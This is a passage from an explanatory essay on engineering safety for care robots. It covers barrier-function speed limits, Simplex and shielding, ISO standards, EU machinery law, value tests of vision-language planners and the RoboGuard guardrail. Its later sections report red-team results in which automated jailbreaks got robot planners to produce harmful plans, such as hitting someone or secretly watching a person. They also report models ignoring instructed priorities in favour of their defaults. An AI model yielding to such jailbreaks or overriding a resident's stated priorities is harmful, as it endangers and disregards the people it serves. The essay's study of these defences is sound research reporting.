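At 0.9 metres from the person, the chair may therefore approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. A user who requests 0.3 m/s gets 0.3, and one who requests 1.0 gets 0.4. This is because the filter picks the permitted command closest to the requested one:

minimise (command − request)², subject to the condition on h

The next table compares this limit with the highest speed from which the chair could still brake hard and stop 0.5 metres away. The chair's top speed is 1.0 m/s.

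| Distance from the person | Limit from the barrier function | Limit if the chair relies on hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

If the user holds the joystick forward from 0.9 metres, the chair is 0.65 metres away after one second and 0.55 metres after two. It keeps getting closer to the half-metre line but never crosses it. She can still steer away at any time.

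The brakes restrict the designer's choice of α. To follow the falling limit, the chair must decelerate at α times its speed. When α is 1 per second, that is 1.0 m/s² at full speed, the most the brakes can provide. If α were 2 per second, the chair could drive faster near people, but its brakes would have to be twice as strong.

None of these formulas includes the user's values, so someone who ranks independence first gets the same limit as someone who ranks it last. Ames and colleagues also show how to add a goal, such as keeping to a set speed. The goal's condition includes an extra term that lets the robot miss the goal with a penalty. The safety condition is a strict constraint with no such term, so the robot can miss its goal by any amount to stay safe but can never break the safety condition to reach its goal.

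### What is proved, and on what assumptions

Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in the safe region and always obeys the condition stays there, provided its commands vary smoothly enough and h is a suitable function. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out, the same condition brings it back. These results hold for every request, so nobody has to test every joystick movement or every ordering of values.

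They are results about a mathematical model of the robot, and the real chair can differ from the model in several ways:

- **The distance may be wrong.** If the sensor reads 0.2 metres too far, the chair stops 0.3 metres from the person.
- **The person may move.** If she walks towards the chair at 0.3 m/s when it is 0.9 metres away, it may approach at only 0.1 m/s. If she walks at 1.0 m/s, it would have to reverse at 0.6 m/s, possibly into somebody else.
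- **The chair may not do what the filter commands.** If a slope adds 0.1 m/s to its speed, the chair settles 0.4 metres from the person.

The last case illustrates a general result. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances, the guarantee applies to a relaxed version of the safe region. Designers who need a true half metre on that slope should allow for this by setting the margin at 0.6 metres.

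The brakes also have limits, so sometimes no available command will meet the condition. To deal with this, Ames and colleagues choose a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define h by the closest the robot would come to danger if it began the manoeuvre now. At 1.0 m/s and 0.9 metres from a person, hard braking would leave the chair 0.2 metres away. That is 0.3 metres short of the half-metre margin, so h is −0.3 and the chair is already outside its safe region, although the person is still beyond the margin. At 1.3 metres, h is 0.1 and the chair is still safe. Inside this safe region, the backup manoeuvre always meets the condition, so the filter always has at least one command it can pass.

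Motors change the chair's speed gradually, but the simple condition assumes the robot can set it instantly. Ames and colleagues describe an extended version for such cases that also accounts for how fast h is changing.

None of this guarantees that the wheelchair reaches its destination. Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning that bad things never happen, from *liveness*, meaning that good things eventually happen. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that adding a filter to a controller that would otherwise reach its goal can make it stop in the wrong place or circle endlessly. For example, if someone is standing between the wheelchair and the door, the chair may stop in front of her and stay there, even if there is room to go round. The value software or the user then has to find another route.

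Ames and colleagues describe tests on several machines, including one in which a small wheeled robot called a Khepera stayed in its lane and kept a minimum time gap behind another robot. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, for example, a follower would keep 1.5 metres back at 1.0 m/s and 0.6 metres back at 0.4 m/s. The researchers treated the set speed as a soft goal and the gap as a strict limit.

In a simulation, a two-legged robot crossed stepping stones spaced at varying distances, where missing a stone by a few centimetres would have made it fall. Two barrier functions kept its swinging foot between two circles so that it landed on the stone, and both functions stayed at or above zero. These tests show that the method can run fast enough to control real wheels and simulated legs. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a care home, because neither robot had to respond to a person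 stepping out in front of it.

### Simplex and shielding

A barrier function needs a good mathematical model of the robot. The *Simplex architecture* needs less, because engineers can leave its complex, high-performing controller unverified. They verify a simple controller that can take over from it. A monitor switches between the two, and it must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

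In the wheelchair, the complex part could be the user, or navigation software that has learned from experience, and the simple part could brake in a straight line. At full speed, the chair must start braking 1.2 metres from a person to stop half a metre away. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the chair can travel 0.1 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch to the simple part at 1.3 metres.

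Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the simple controller, which might be a few hundred lines of code, no matter how large the navigation software becomes. The drawback is that the simple controller takes over all at once. Designers also need a rule for returning control to the navigation software, such as waiting until the path has been clear for two seconds. Without one, the chair may switch back and forth between the two near the limit.

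*Shielding* applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. Before training, engineers write a model of the possible results of each action and use it to find the states from which the robot can always avoid an accident. A program called a shield then blocks any action that could take the robot out of those states. It can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one. The learner can still earn more reward for respecting privacy or saving time, but only through actions that the shield allows.

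A shield must block any action that would leave the robot unable to stop in time. Suppose the chair is moving at 1.0 m/s, is 0.8 metres from a person, and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. Carrying on for one more step would not hit her, but it would leave 0.6 metres, and the chair needs 0.7 metres to stop. The shield therefore blocks "carry on" now, while the chair can still brake in time.

The guarantee depends on how well the model matches reality. If the model assumes that people stand still, the shield will permit actions that are dangerous near someone who is walking. The number of states also grows quickly. With 100 positions and ten speeds for the chair and 100 positions for one person, the model has 100,000 states. A second person raises that to 10 million, so designers often have to simplify the model, for example by ignoring people who are far away.

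### Standards for care robots and humanoids

The main international safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482, first published in 2014. By June 2026, the final draft of a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting approval. The draft covers robots for personal and commercial use, sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on *functional safety*, which concerns whether safety functions work when needed.

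IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the revision addresses hazards, risk assessment and different uses but does not set limits or propose test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a problem because people and home robots interact in complex ways. A manufacturer following the standard would still have to justify its own figure for, say, the half-metre margin.

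ISO 13849, whose first part was revised in 2023, is a general machinery standard for the parts of control systems that carry out safety functions. It grades these functions into five *performance levels*, from a to e, by how likely they are to fail dangerously. At level d, a function should average less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous use. Some designs in the standard use two channels so that one fault cannot disable the function.

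A performance level measures how reliably a safety function works, but designers still have to choose the function's limits well. A brake at level e will engage very reliably, but it will not protect people if it engages at 0.4 metres and the chair needs 0.7 metres to stop.

Humanoid robots fit these standards poorly. Most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing (IEEE, 2025). The usual response to a fault is to cut the power, but a robot that balances actively may then fall on someone.

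A new standard will cover some of these machines. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards leave a gap because the one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. By June 2026, the new standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft, an earlier stage than the final draft of ISO 13482. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard may be ready in mid-2028.

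That standard will apply only to industrial settings, so it would not cover a humanoid that helps residents out of bed. ISO has also begun work on requirements common to service and industrial robots, but its *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026) was only a working draft in April 2026.

### What European machinery law requires

Machinery law is mandatory, while standards are usually voluntary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A powered wheelchair would normally also have to meet the EU's medical device rules.

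The Regulation comes close to requiring the separation that Poulsen proposed. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" if they could lead to a hazardous situation. The ban covers changes made by the machine itself, including while it is learning, and by operators. The definition of an operator includes anyone who operates, adjusts or cleans the machine, so it seems to cover a resident and her carers as well as technicians.

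A value priority list complies with this rule as long as no ordering can create a hazard. A robot could learn that a resident prefers it to knock, but it could not learn to brake later because she is impatient. The rule covers any setting that could be hazardous to change, whichever menu or file contains it.

Further provisions apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning roughly that they keep changing through learning. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. The machines must be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data remain available for a year. People must also be able to correct the machines at any time to keep them safe.

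According to a European Parliament summary of the law, an outside body must assess any safety function that depends on self-evolving machine learning. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep machine learning out of the safety layer. A robot that learned only its resident's preferences and used a fixed program to stop would probably avoid this assessment.

The boundary is unclear, though, because the Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". For example, engineers might use machine learning to train a program to recognise people, then freeze it before sale so that it no longer changes. Manufacturers will need guidance on whether such a program counts as self-evolving.

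Other provisions resemble the arrangement with separate hardware. Protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has ordered it to. If one component of a protective device fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard.

The Regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause. Barrier functions do not measure stress. A robot that always stopped half a metre away could still frighten a resident by coming up behind her. Part of what the law treats as safety therefore depends on how a particular person feels about the robot, and manufacturers will have to address that part when they design the robot's ordinary behaviour.

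The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law appeared on 24 July 2026. Under the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), machinery will follow the Machinery Regulation instead. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

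Under the same law, AI systems used only for purposes such as convenience or assisting the user are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that chooses between knocking and walking in would probably not count, but software that decides whether to stay near a resident who often falls might, because if it fails she could lie on the floor unnoticed. The legal category may therefore include some of the choices that Poulsen and Burmeister leave to the value customiser.

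### Updating a fixed function

Engineers must be able to change even a fixed safety function, because machines wear out. If the wheelchair's braking weakened from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s², its stopping distance from full speed would grow from 0.7 to 0.825 metres. A limit that was correct when the chair was new would then be 12.5 centimetres too short.

A controlled update could go like this:

1. Engineers measure the weaker braking and repeat the risk assessment.
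2. They change the limit in a copy of the safety software, test it, and have somebody who did not write the change review it.
3. The manufacturer adds a digital signature. The safety computer rejects any update without a valid one.
4. A technician installs the update while the chair is empty and standing still, then tests an emergency stop.
5. The chair records the new version, and the technician keeps the old one in case the update causes a fault.

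The value software has no role in this. It could report that the chair has been stopping late, but engineers would decide how to respond.

European Union law supports much of this procedure. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate corruption, and users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any changes to that software. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years after each upload.

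The Regulation also defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protection. Adjusting the braking distance within a range the manufacturer has assessed would not normally qualify. If a care home had its own contractor raise the chair's top speed to 2.0 m/s, that change probably would qualify, because the chair would need 2.4 metres to stop with its original brakes.

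## Robots that choose with vision-language models

A separate safety computer can check a robot's commands without any information about how the robot chose them. Newer robots often choose commands using a *vision-language model*, a program that takes images and text and produces text. The model has no list of value priorities that a resident could read or correct.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how Google's model works as a robot's planner. Developers send it live video and sound and give it tools, such as a navigation program or a *vision-language-action model*, which turns images and instructions into movements. The planner breaks a request into steps, calls a tool for each step, and uses the video to judge whether the step worked. In a demonstration, it directed Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch popcorn.

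At the bathroom door, such a planner would receive a camera image, the resident's words and any instructions from staff, and might produce the step "follow her in". How far its choices put her health before her privacy depends on numerical parameters set during training, and nobody can read a ranking of values from them. Researchers have to give the model many situations and record its choices to find out which values it tends to put first.

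### The RobotValues test

Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built a large test of this kind in *Robot Values*. In one scene, a hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop the floor before somebody slips, or it can comfort her.

Photographing real homes would have raised privacy problems, so Han and colleagues generated the scenes:

1. They drew a person from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries, and added a room and a time of day.
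2. A language model wrote a household scene in which a robot has to make a choice.
3. A model wrote 17 possible actions, each based on a different value. The values came from Abbo and colleagues' work and an earlier list of norms for household robots.
4. A model wrote how each person affected might react to each action, and used the reactions to label the value that the action puts first.
5. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

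Another language model checked the results against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the scene was realistic and whether an action ignored a major danger. One researcher then spent about 30 hours looking through the remaining images. This left 8,707 of the original 16,000 scenes, with 59,612 actions in total, or about seven per scene.

Han and colleagues tested ten models that robotics researchers use, most of them small, with two to eight billion parameters. They first had each model pick the most appropriate action for each scene five times, with the actions in a different order each time, because a model's choice can depend on where an option appears in the list.

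To estimate preferences from these picks, the researchers treated each one as a series of contests that the chosen action's value won against the values of the rejected actions. They then fitted a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each value i a strength wᵢ such that:

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

For example, if safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, safety would win 75% of their contests. In the results, safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) scored consistently high. Privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored lower across several models.

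A preference for safety isn't necessarily a fault, and Draper and Sorell's focus groups mostly shared it in Louis's case. But the filtering had already removed actions that ignored major dangers, so the models often rejected the private option when it was reasonably safe.

### When the model is told what to put first

In the second part of the test, the researchers named a value and told the model to choose an action that prioritised it. The models did well when this value matched their default choice, and badly when it did not:

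| Requested value | Correct choices, lowest to highest model | Correct choices if picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's default | 65.3% to 79.7% | About 35% |
| Different from the model's default | 13.4% to 24.6% | About 20% |

When the values conflicted, the models chose wrongly about 80% of the time on average, no better than picking at random. The instruction probably had some effect, since the models did not usually choose the requested value in these cases without it, but the effect was far too weak for a resident to rely on.

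Han and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that a model sometimes fails to recognise which value an action serves, so it cannot find the action it has been told to choose. They tested this by asking each model to name the value behind each action. Models that answered correctly followed the instruction more often, but only 15.9% to 29.3% of the time. The second cause is therefore that a model tends to keep to its default even when it can identify the alternative.

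Average accuracy in conflicting cases rose from about 19% to 25% when the researchers replaced broad values with specific descriptions, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". Some of that gain may come from easier cases, because two specific values can both be forms of safety.

Extra training on RobotValues scenes helped much more. It raised the accuracy of one of the smallest models in conflicting cases from 17.96% to 77.80%, though the model would still fail to follow the requested value in more than one in five of these cases. The test scenes were new to the model but came from the same generator as the training scenes, so it may partly have learned how the generator labels actions. On a separate set of questions about values, its accuracy rose only from 47.98% to 53.50%.

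### How far the results apply

A language model, not real residents, generated the reactions to these actions, and the labels that count as correct depend on those reactions. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic filtering and mostly agreed with it, but agreement was weakest on whether to accept a scene as a whole (an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). Their checks also cannot show whether an older woman in Libya would see her privacy as the model described it.

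The models chose from a written list, whereas a robot's planner usually has to generate the options itself, and its options might never include waiting outside and listening. Han and colleagues also left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and found Google's specialised robot planner too expensive to test on all the scenes. Larger models may well follow such instructions better, so we can't assume the 80% figure applies to them without a test.

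The results suggest that writing "privacy comes first" in the robot's instructions may not keep its camera out of the bathroom of the resident at risk of falling. A robot using strict ranking would at least apply her top value every time, but a model-driven robot may go in because its training favoured watching over people, and then give a plausible explanation about the danger of falls.

Designers could limit the model to what it does well, describing the scene and suggesting behaviours, and have simpler, ordinary software choose among them using the resident's list. This would address the model's bias toward its default but not its mistakes about which value a behaviour serves. For familiar behaviours, such as filming in a bathroom, staff could label the values by hand.

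### Robot constitutions

Planners also need to avoid dangers that a distance limit does not cover. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates *action safety*, which keeps a robot's movements within physical limits, from *decision safety*, which depends on what the objects are and what is happening around them. A control barrier function can keep an arm from hitting someone, but it cannot represent that a soft toy should not go on a hot stove.

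One response is a *robot constitution*, a set of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of the model's prompt. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated theirs from examples. They gave a model ordinary pictures from robots and head-mounted cameras and asked it to suggest a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator made the change, and the model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones.

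The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on hospital injury reports. The benchmark tests whether a model's judgements about which instructions are undesirable match people's. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model identified the fire hazard, cited the rule the instruction broke and suggested turning the stove off first.

With the best constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or one written by hand. Automatically revising another constitution to handle difficult cases raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for everybody, and they value written rules partly because people can read and change them. A care home, for example, could quickly add a rule about bathrooms. But even with the best constitution, the model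 disagreed with people on nearly one question in six, and the RobotValues results give reason to doubt that it would follow a new rule that went against its default.

### Newer models and safety tests

Developers can also train a model on safety questions. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google did this with its robot planners. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* describes how Google later trained models to reason about limits given in their instructions. Such a limit might be the maximum force a particular arm may use.

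*ARC* (2026) reports that three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, each broke at least 30% of these limits when they also had to reason about physics and images. Google's July 2026 planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu report that it stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and had it resume work once the area was clear.

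With that release, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe requests to use a tool, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. Asking when unsure would be useful for a robot at a bathroom door. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents the model of that name, which Google released on 10 November 2026, as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google also published a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon.

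These are large improvements in avoiding harm. Following a resident's priorities is a different skill, because the robot may have to choose between actions that are both acceptable, such as going into the bathroom or staying outside. *ARC* adds that ASIMOV-Agentic does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

Google does not treat its models as safety functions either. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for an earlier version, describes stopping near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the July planner, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), says not to use the planner for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A care-home robot built on this planner would need another way to guarantee that it stops.

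### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A *guardrail* is a separate program that checks a planner's output before the robot carries it out. SLEEC rules could serve as one, but somebody has to write them for each kind of situation.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed a guardrail called RoboGuard that starts from three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. It works in two stages:

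1. **Interpret the rules.** A second language model reads the rules, a description of the robot and its current map. It works out what each rule means in this place and writes the result in *temporal logic*, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. If a person is in region 4, for example, it might write "never go to region 4".
2. **Check the plan.** Conventional software translates the planner's steps into the same language and tests them in order. It passes a plan that obeys the constraints and replaces one that does not.

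The second model never receives the user's messages, so a user cannot prompt it to ignore a rule. Ravichandran and colleagues tested the design with a planner based on GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models. They requested seven harmful behaviours, including hitting someone, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching a person, and reworded each request several times.

| Test | Harmful plans that got through without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
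|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Automated jailbreak, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak by an attacker who can see RoboGuard's internal state, simulation | Not measured | 5.2% |
| Automated jailbreak, real wheeled robot | 100% | 0% |

The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks. The first row shows that the planner, relying only on its own training, refused nearly every plain request but far fewer under a deliberate attack. Gemini 4 Argon's 99.5% resistance suggests that newer models need less help resisting such attacks, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

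Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints it receives. The proof does not cover the first stage, where the failures occurred. For instance, the second model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the share of harmful plans that got through rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because it cannot protect a person the robot has not detected.

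*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system with similar problems. The system works out safe boundaries from camera images. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

RoboGuard would have particular trouble with the bathroom. It might interpret "respect privacy" as "never enter" and "do not harm anyone" as requiring the robot to check on a resident who has gone quiet. A plan must satisfy every constraint, so if RoboGuard derived both constraints, no plan would pass. It resolves conflicts between the rules and the plan, but has no method for conflicts among the rules. The harmless test tasks, such as finding objects, did not raise this problem.

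*LEASH* (2026) describes a newer guardrail that works with nearly any model-driven robot. It made robots safer in a test with 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Its three checkpoints use the same safety policy as the planner, so they don't contradict the planner's decisions. However, if the policy omits something, the planner and all three checkpoints will omit it too.

### Which rules count as fixed

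Whether a rule counts as fixed depends on whether the planner can override it.

| Where the rule is | Example | Can the planner override it? | Is it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | "Privacy comes first" | Yes | No |
| Trained into the model | Extra training on safety questions | Yes, though perhaps rarely | No |
| Outside, interpreted by a second model | RoboGuard's privacy rule | No, but the second model may misread it | Only the checking is fixed |
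| Outside, as an exact limit | A bathroom boundary on the robot's map | No | Yes, if the robot knows where it is |

The model treats a rule in its prompt as one more piece of text to consider. Tsai and colleagues point out that the models that control robots' movements do not guarantee such a rule priority over later requests. Training a model to follow a rule makes the rule harder for a user to remove, but the trained model only tends to follow it, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) accepts that no training will cover every situation a robot meets.

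Authorized people can still change a rule that is enforced outside the model. Tsai and colleagues propose giving the robot its task and its restrictions as separate inputs, with a check outside the model on who may change a restriction. In their example, a homeowner bars the robot from one room and a guest asks it to go in. The guest may make requests, but only the homeowner may change the restriction.

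The same arrangement would suit a value that the resident can adjust, such as privacy. She could decide each morning whether the robot may enter the bathroom. If she said no, software outside the planner would remove "go in and watch" from the robot's options, so the model could not override her decision.

### Privacy settings on a home robot

NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X, already has settings for particular rooms. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reports that 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, for at least $20,000. When NEO cannot do a job by itself, a 1X employee can control it remotely and see through its cameras.

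According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, an app lets owners choose when operators may take control of the robot and mark rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms as no-go zones. 1X promises to blur people's faces. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) adds that an operator needs the owner's approval, and that rings on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active.

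Most of these settings hide a person from the company's staff more than from the robot. Blurring changes what the operator sees, but the camera still has to film the person. Ynetnews describes the no-go zones as applying under remote control, so an owner who wants to keep the robot out of the bathroom would need to check that the zones also apply when it works on its own. The owner also gives approval, and in a care home the owner would probably be the provider, not the resident.

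1X has a commercial reason to want fewer restrictions. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data the owner shares. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who replied, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy with it, according to *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. The respondents were not a representative sample, and few of them were probably choosing between a robot and a care home.

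1X is less flexible about physical risk and does not allow NEO to pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, even if its owner asks. A no-go zone could be just as firm if 1X enforces it in the navigation software rather than through an instruction to the model. A no-go zone that covers the bathroom would need an exception for emergencies if the owner wants the robot's help after a fall there.

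## Where fixed safety functions fall short

Braking is easy to exclude from the decisions a robot makes at run time. Engineers can set the stopping distance in advance, stopping rarely hurts anyone, almost everyone wants the robot to avoid hitting them, and the brakes can have their own sensor. A robot that lifts, feeds or watches over a resident needs other functions to protect her from injury, and most of them lack at least one of these advantages.

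### Every limit accepts some risk

A robot that moves among people always has some chance of hurting one of them, because a wheel can slip or a resident can step backwards at the wrong moment. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways to apply an absolute ban when it is uncertain whether an action will break it. The ban can cover every action that might break it, only actions certain to break it, or actions whose chance of breaking it exceeds a threshold.

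A fixed rule against injury needs a threshold for acceptable risk. Banning every action that might injure someone would stop a care robot from delivering anything, and even a parked robot might trip somebody. The rule would prevent almost nothing if it banned only actions sure to injure someone, because a collision is hardly ever certain beforehand. Safety standards therefore use a threshold. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the first edition of the care robot standard, aims to eliminate risks or reduce them "to an acceptable level".

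But setting a threshold is itself a trade-off. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes a program that could plan a route through a zone where contact was likely or around it. Cutting the permitted chance of contact from 30% to 2% raised the average cost of a trip by about half, from 22.41 to 33.99. Whoever chooses 2% has decided that the extra safety is worth the longer trips. The limit also held only on average, so individual runs could exceed it.

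A risk threshold can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised this problem for absolute moral rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells its example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. The person with the rifle may kill someone who is causing an avalanche on purpose but must never kill an innocent person, and she can't tell whether either skier is innocent. If she may shoot when the chance of killing an innocent person is below a limit, each shot can be permissible while shooting both skiers is not, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent can exceed the limit.

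If each of two independent acts has a probability p of going wrong, the probability that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

Suppose a robot may not take any action with more than a 1% chance of hitting somebody, and passing each of two residents in a corridor carries a 0.8% chance. The robot may pass either resident, but a plan to pass both fails the test because it carries a risk of about 1.6%. Whether the robot can deliver lunch therefore depends on whether its software checks each pass separately or the whole trip. Checking each pass separately doesn't limit the total risk, and after 100 such passes there is about a 55% chance that the robot has hit somebody.

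One way to prevent this is to apply the limit to everything the robot does over a long period. Huemer objects that any long-running policy would then break the limit. Courts that try millions of people, for example, will almost certainly punish somebody innocent, however careful they are. A robot that passed ten people a day and had to keep its total risk for the year below 1% could accept a risk of only about 1 in 360,000 each time. If it used up the 1% in January, it would have to stand still for the rest of the year.

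The limit could instead apply to each person. Both residents in the corridor face a risk below 1%, so the robot may pass them both. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a robot following this rule would expose many people to a risk just below the limit rather than one person to a risk just above it. It would drive past 50 people at a 0.9% risk each rather than one person at 1.1%, even though it would have a 36% chance of hitting at least one of the 50.

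In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Christian Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately, so that two permissible acts remain permissible together. He accepts the awkward consequence that if the only way to stop the skiers were to shoot both with a single bullet, doing so would be forbidden, because that one choice would carry the combined risk. Similarly, the robot would be allowed to pass both residents if it had room to stop between them, but not if it had to pass them in one go.

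For robots, the best answer is probably to treat risk as a rate. Performance levels for safety functions are already defined in dangerous failures per hour, which makes it obvious that harm accumulates. People can then decide whether the total is acceptable, given what the robot does for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who would accept exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her. The risk may well pass this test for a resident who gets her meals from the robot, but that is less clear for someone who shares a corridor with the robot and never uses it.

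Excluding safety from the robot's choices moves the trade-off to design time, where people can discuss it and delays during operation cannot affect it. Designers lose this advantage if they give the robot a risk limit and let it minimise a cost function within that limit. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* that standard methods then exploit the permitted failures to lower the cost.

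In Schmid and colleagues' simplest example, a system can choose an action that has no cost and always fails, or one that has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the system has to succeed 25% of the time, the lowest-cost policy is to choose the second action only half the time. They correct this by counting only the cost of successful runs, so that failing no longer lowers the cost. The system can then choose the second action every time and succeed 50% of the time. A care robot needs this correction if a lower-cost route could end in an injury.

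### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping usually makes a delivery robot safe, but a robot that stops halfway through lifting a resident out of bed leaves her hanging in the air. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) describes the physical part of this task as raising the patient at a certain angle, speed and force and placing her safely in a wheelchair. She is vulnerable throughout and has to trust whoever is lifting her.

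Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, lists three standard ways to stop a machine. The last column of this table applies them to a lift.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Possible result halfway through a lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | A jolt, or a fall if the brakes do not hold |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts the power | She hangs there, and the motors cannot lower her |
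| 2 | Stops and holds its position with the power on | She hangs there, but the robot may still be able to lower her |

The company's arms respond to a fault with category 0 or 1. That is reasonable for a machine that handles parts, but none of the three categories puts a resident down. Designers of a lifting robot therefore have to choose a *safe state*, the condition that does the least harm if something fails, for each stage of the task:

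1. They divide the lift into stages, according to what is supporting her weight.
2. For each stage, they compare the likely injuries if the robot stops, carries on or goes back.
3. They check that the robot can still reach the chosen state after a fault, for example by using a reserve battery.
4. They decide what it should do if it cannot.

While her weight is still on the mattress, the robot can stop and slowly withdraw its arms. If she is just above the bed, it should lower her back down. If she is halfway to the wheelchair, it should hold her, call staff, and lower her onto whichever surface is closer and clear. Once she is sitting securely, it can simply stop.

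Two safety functions can still require opposite actions. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define a safety margin for contact between a robot and a person:

margin = 1 − F/Fₘₐₓ

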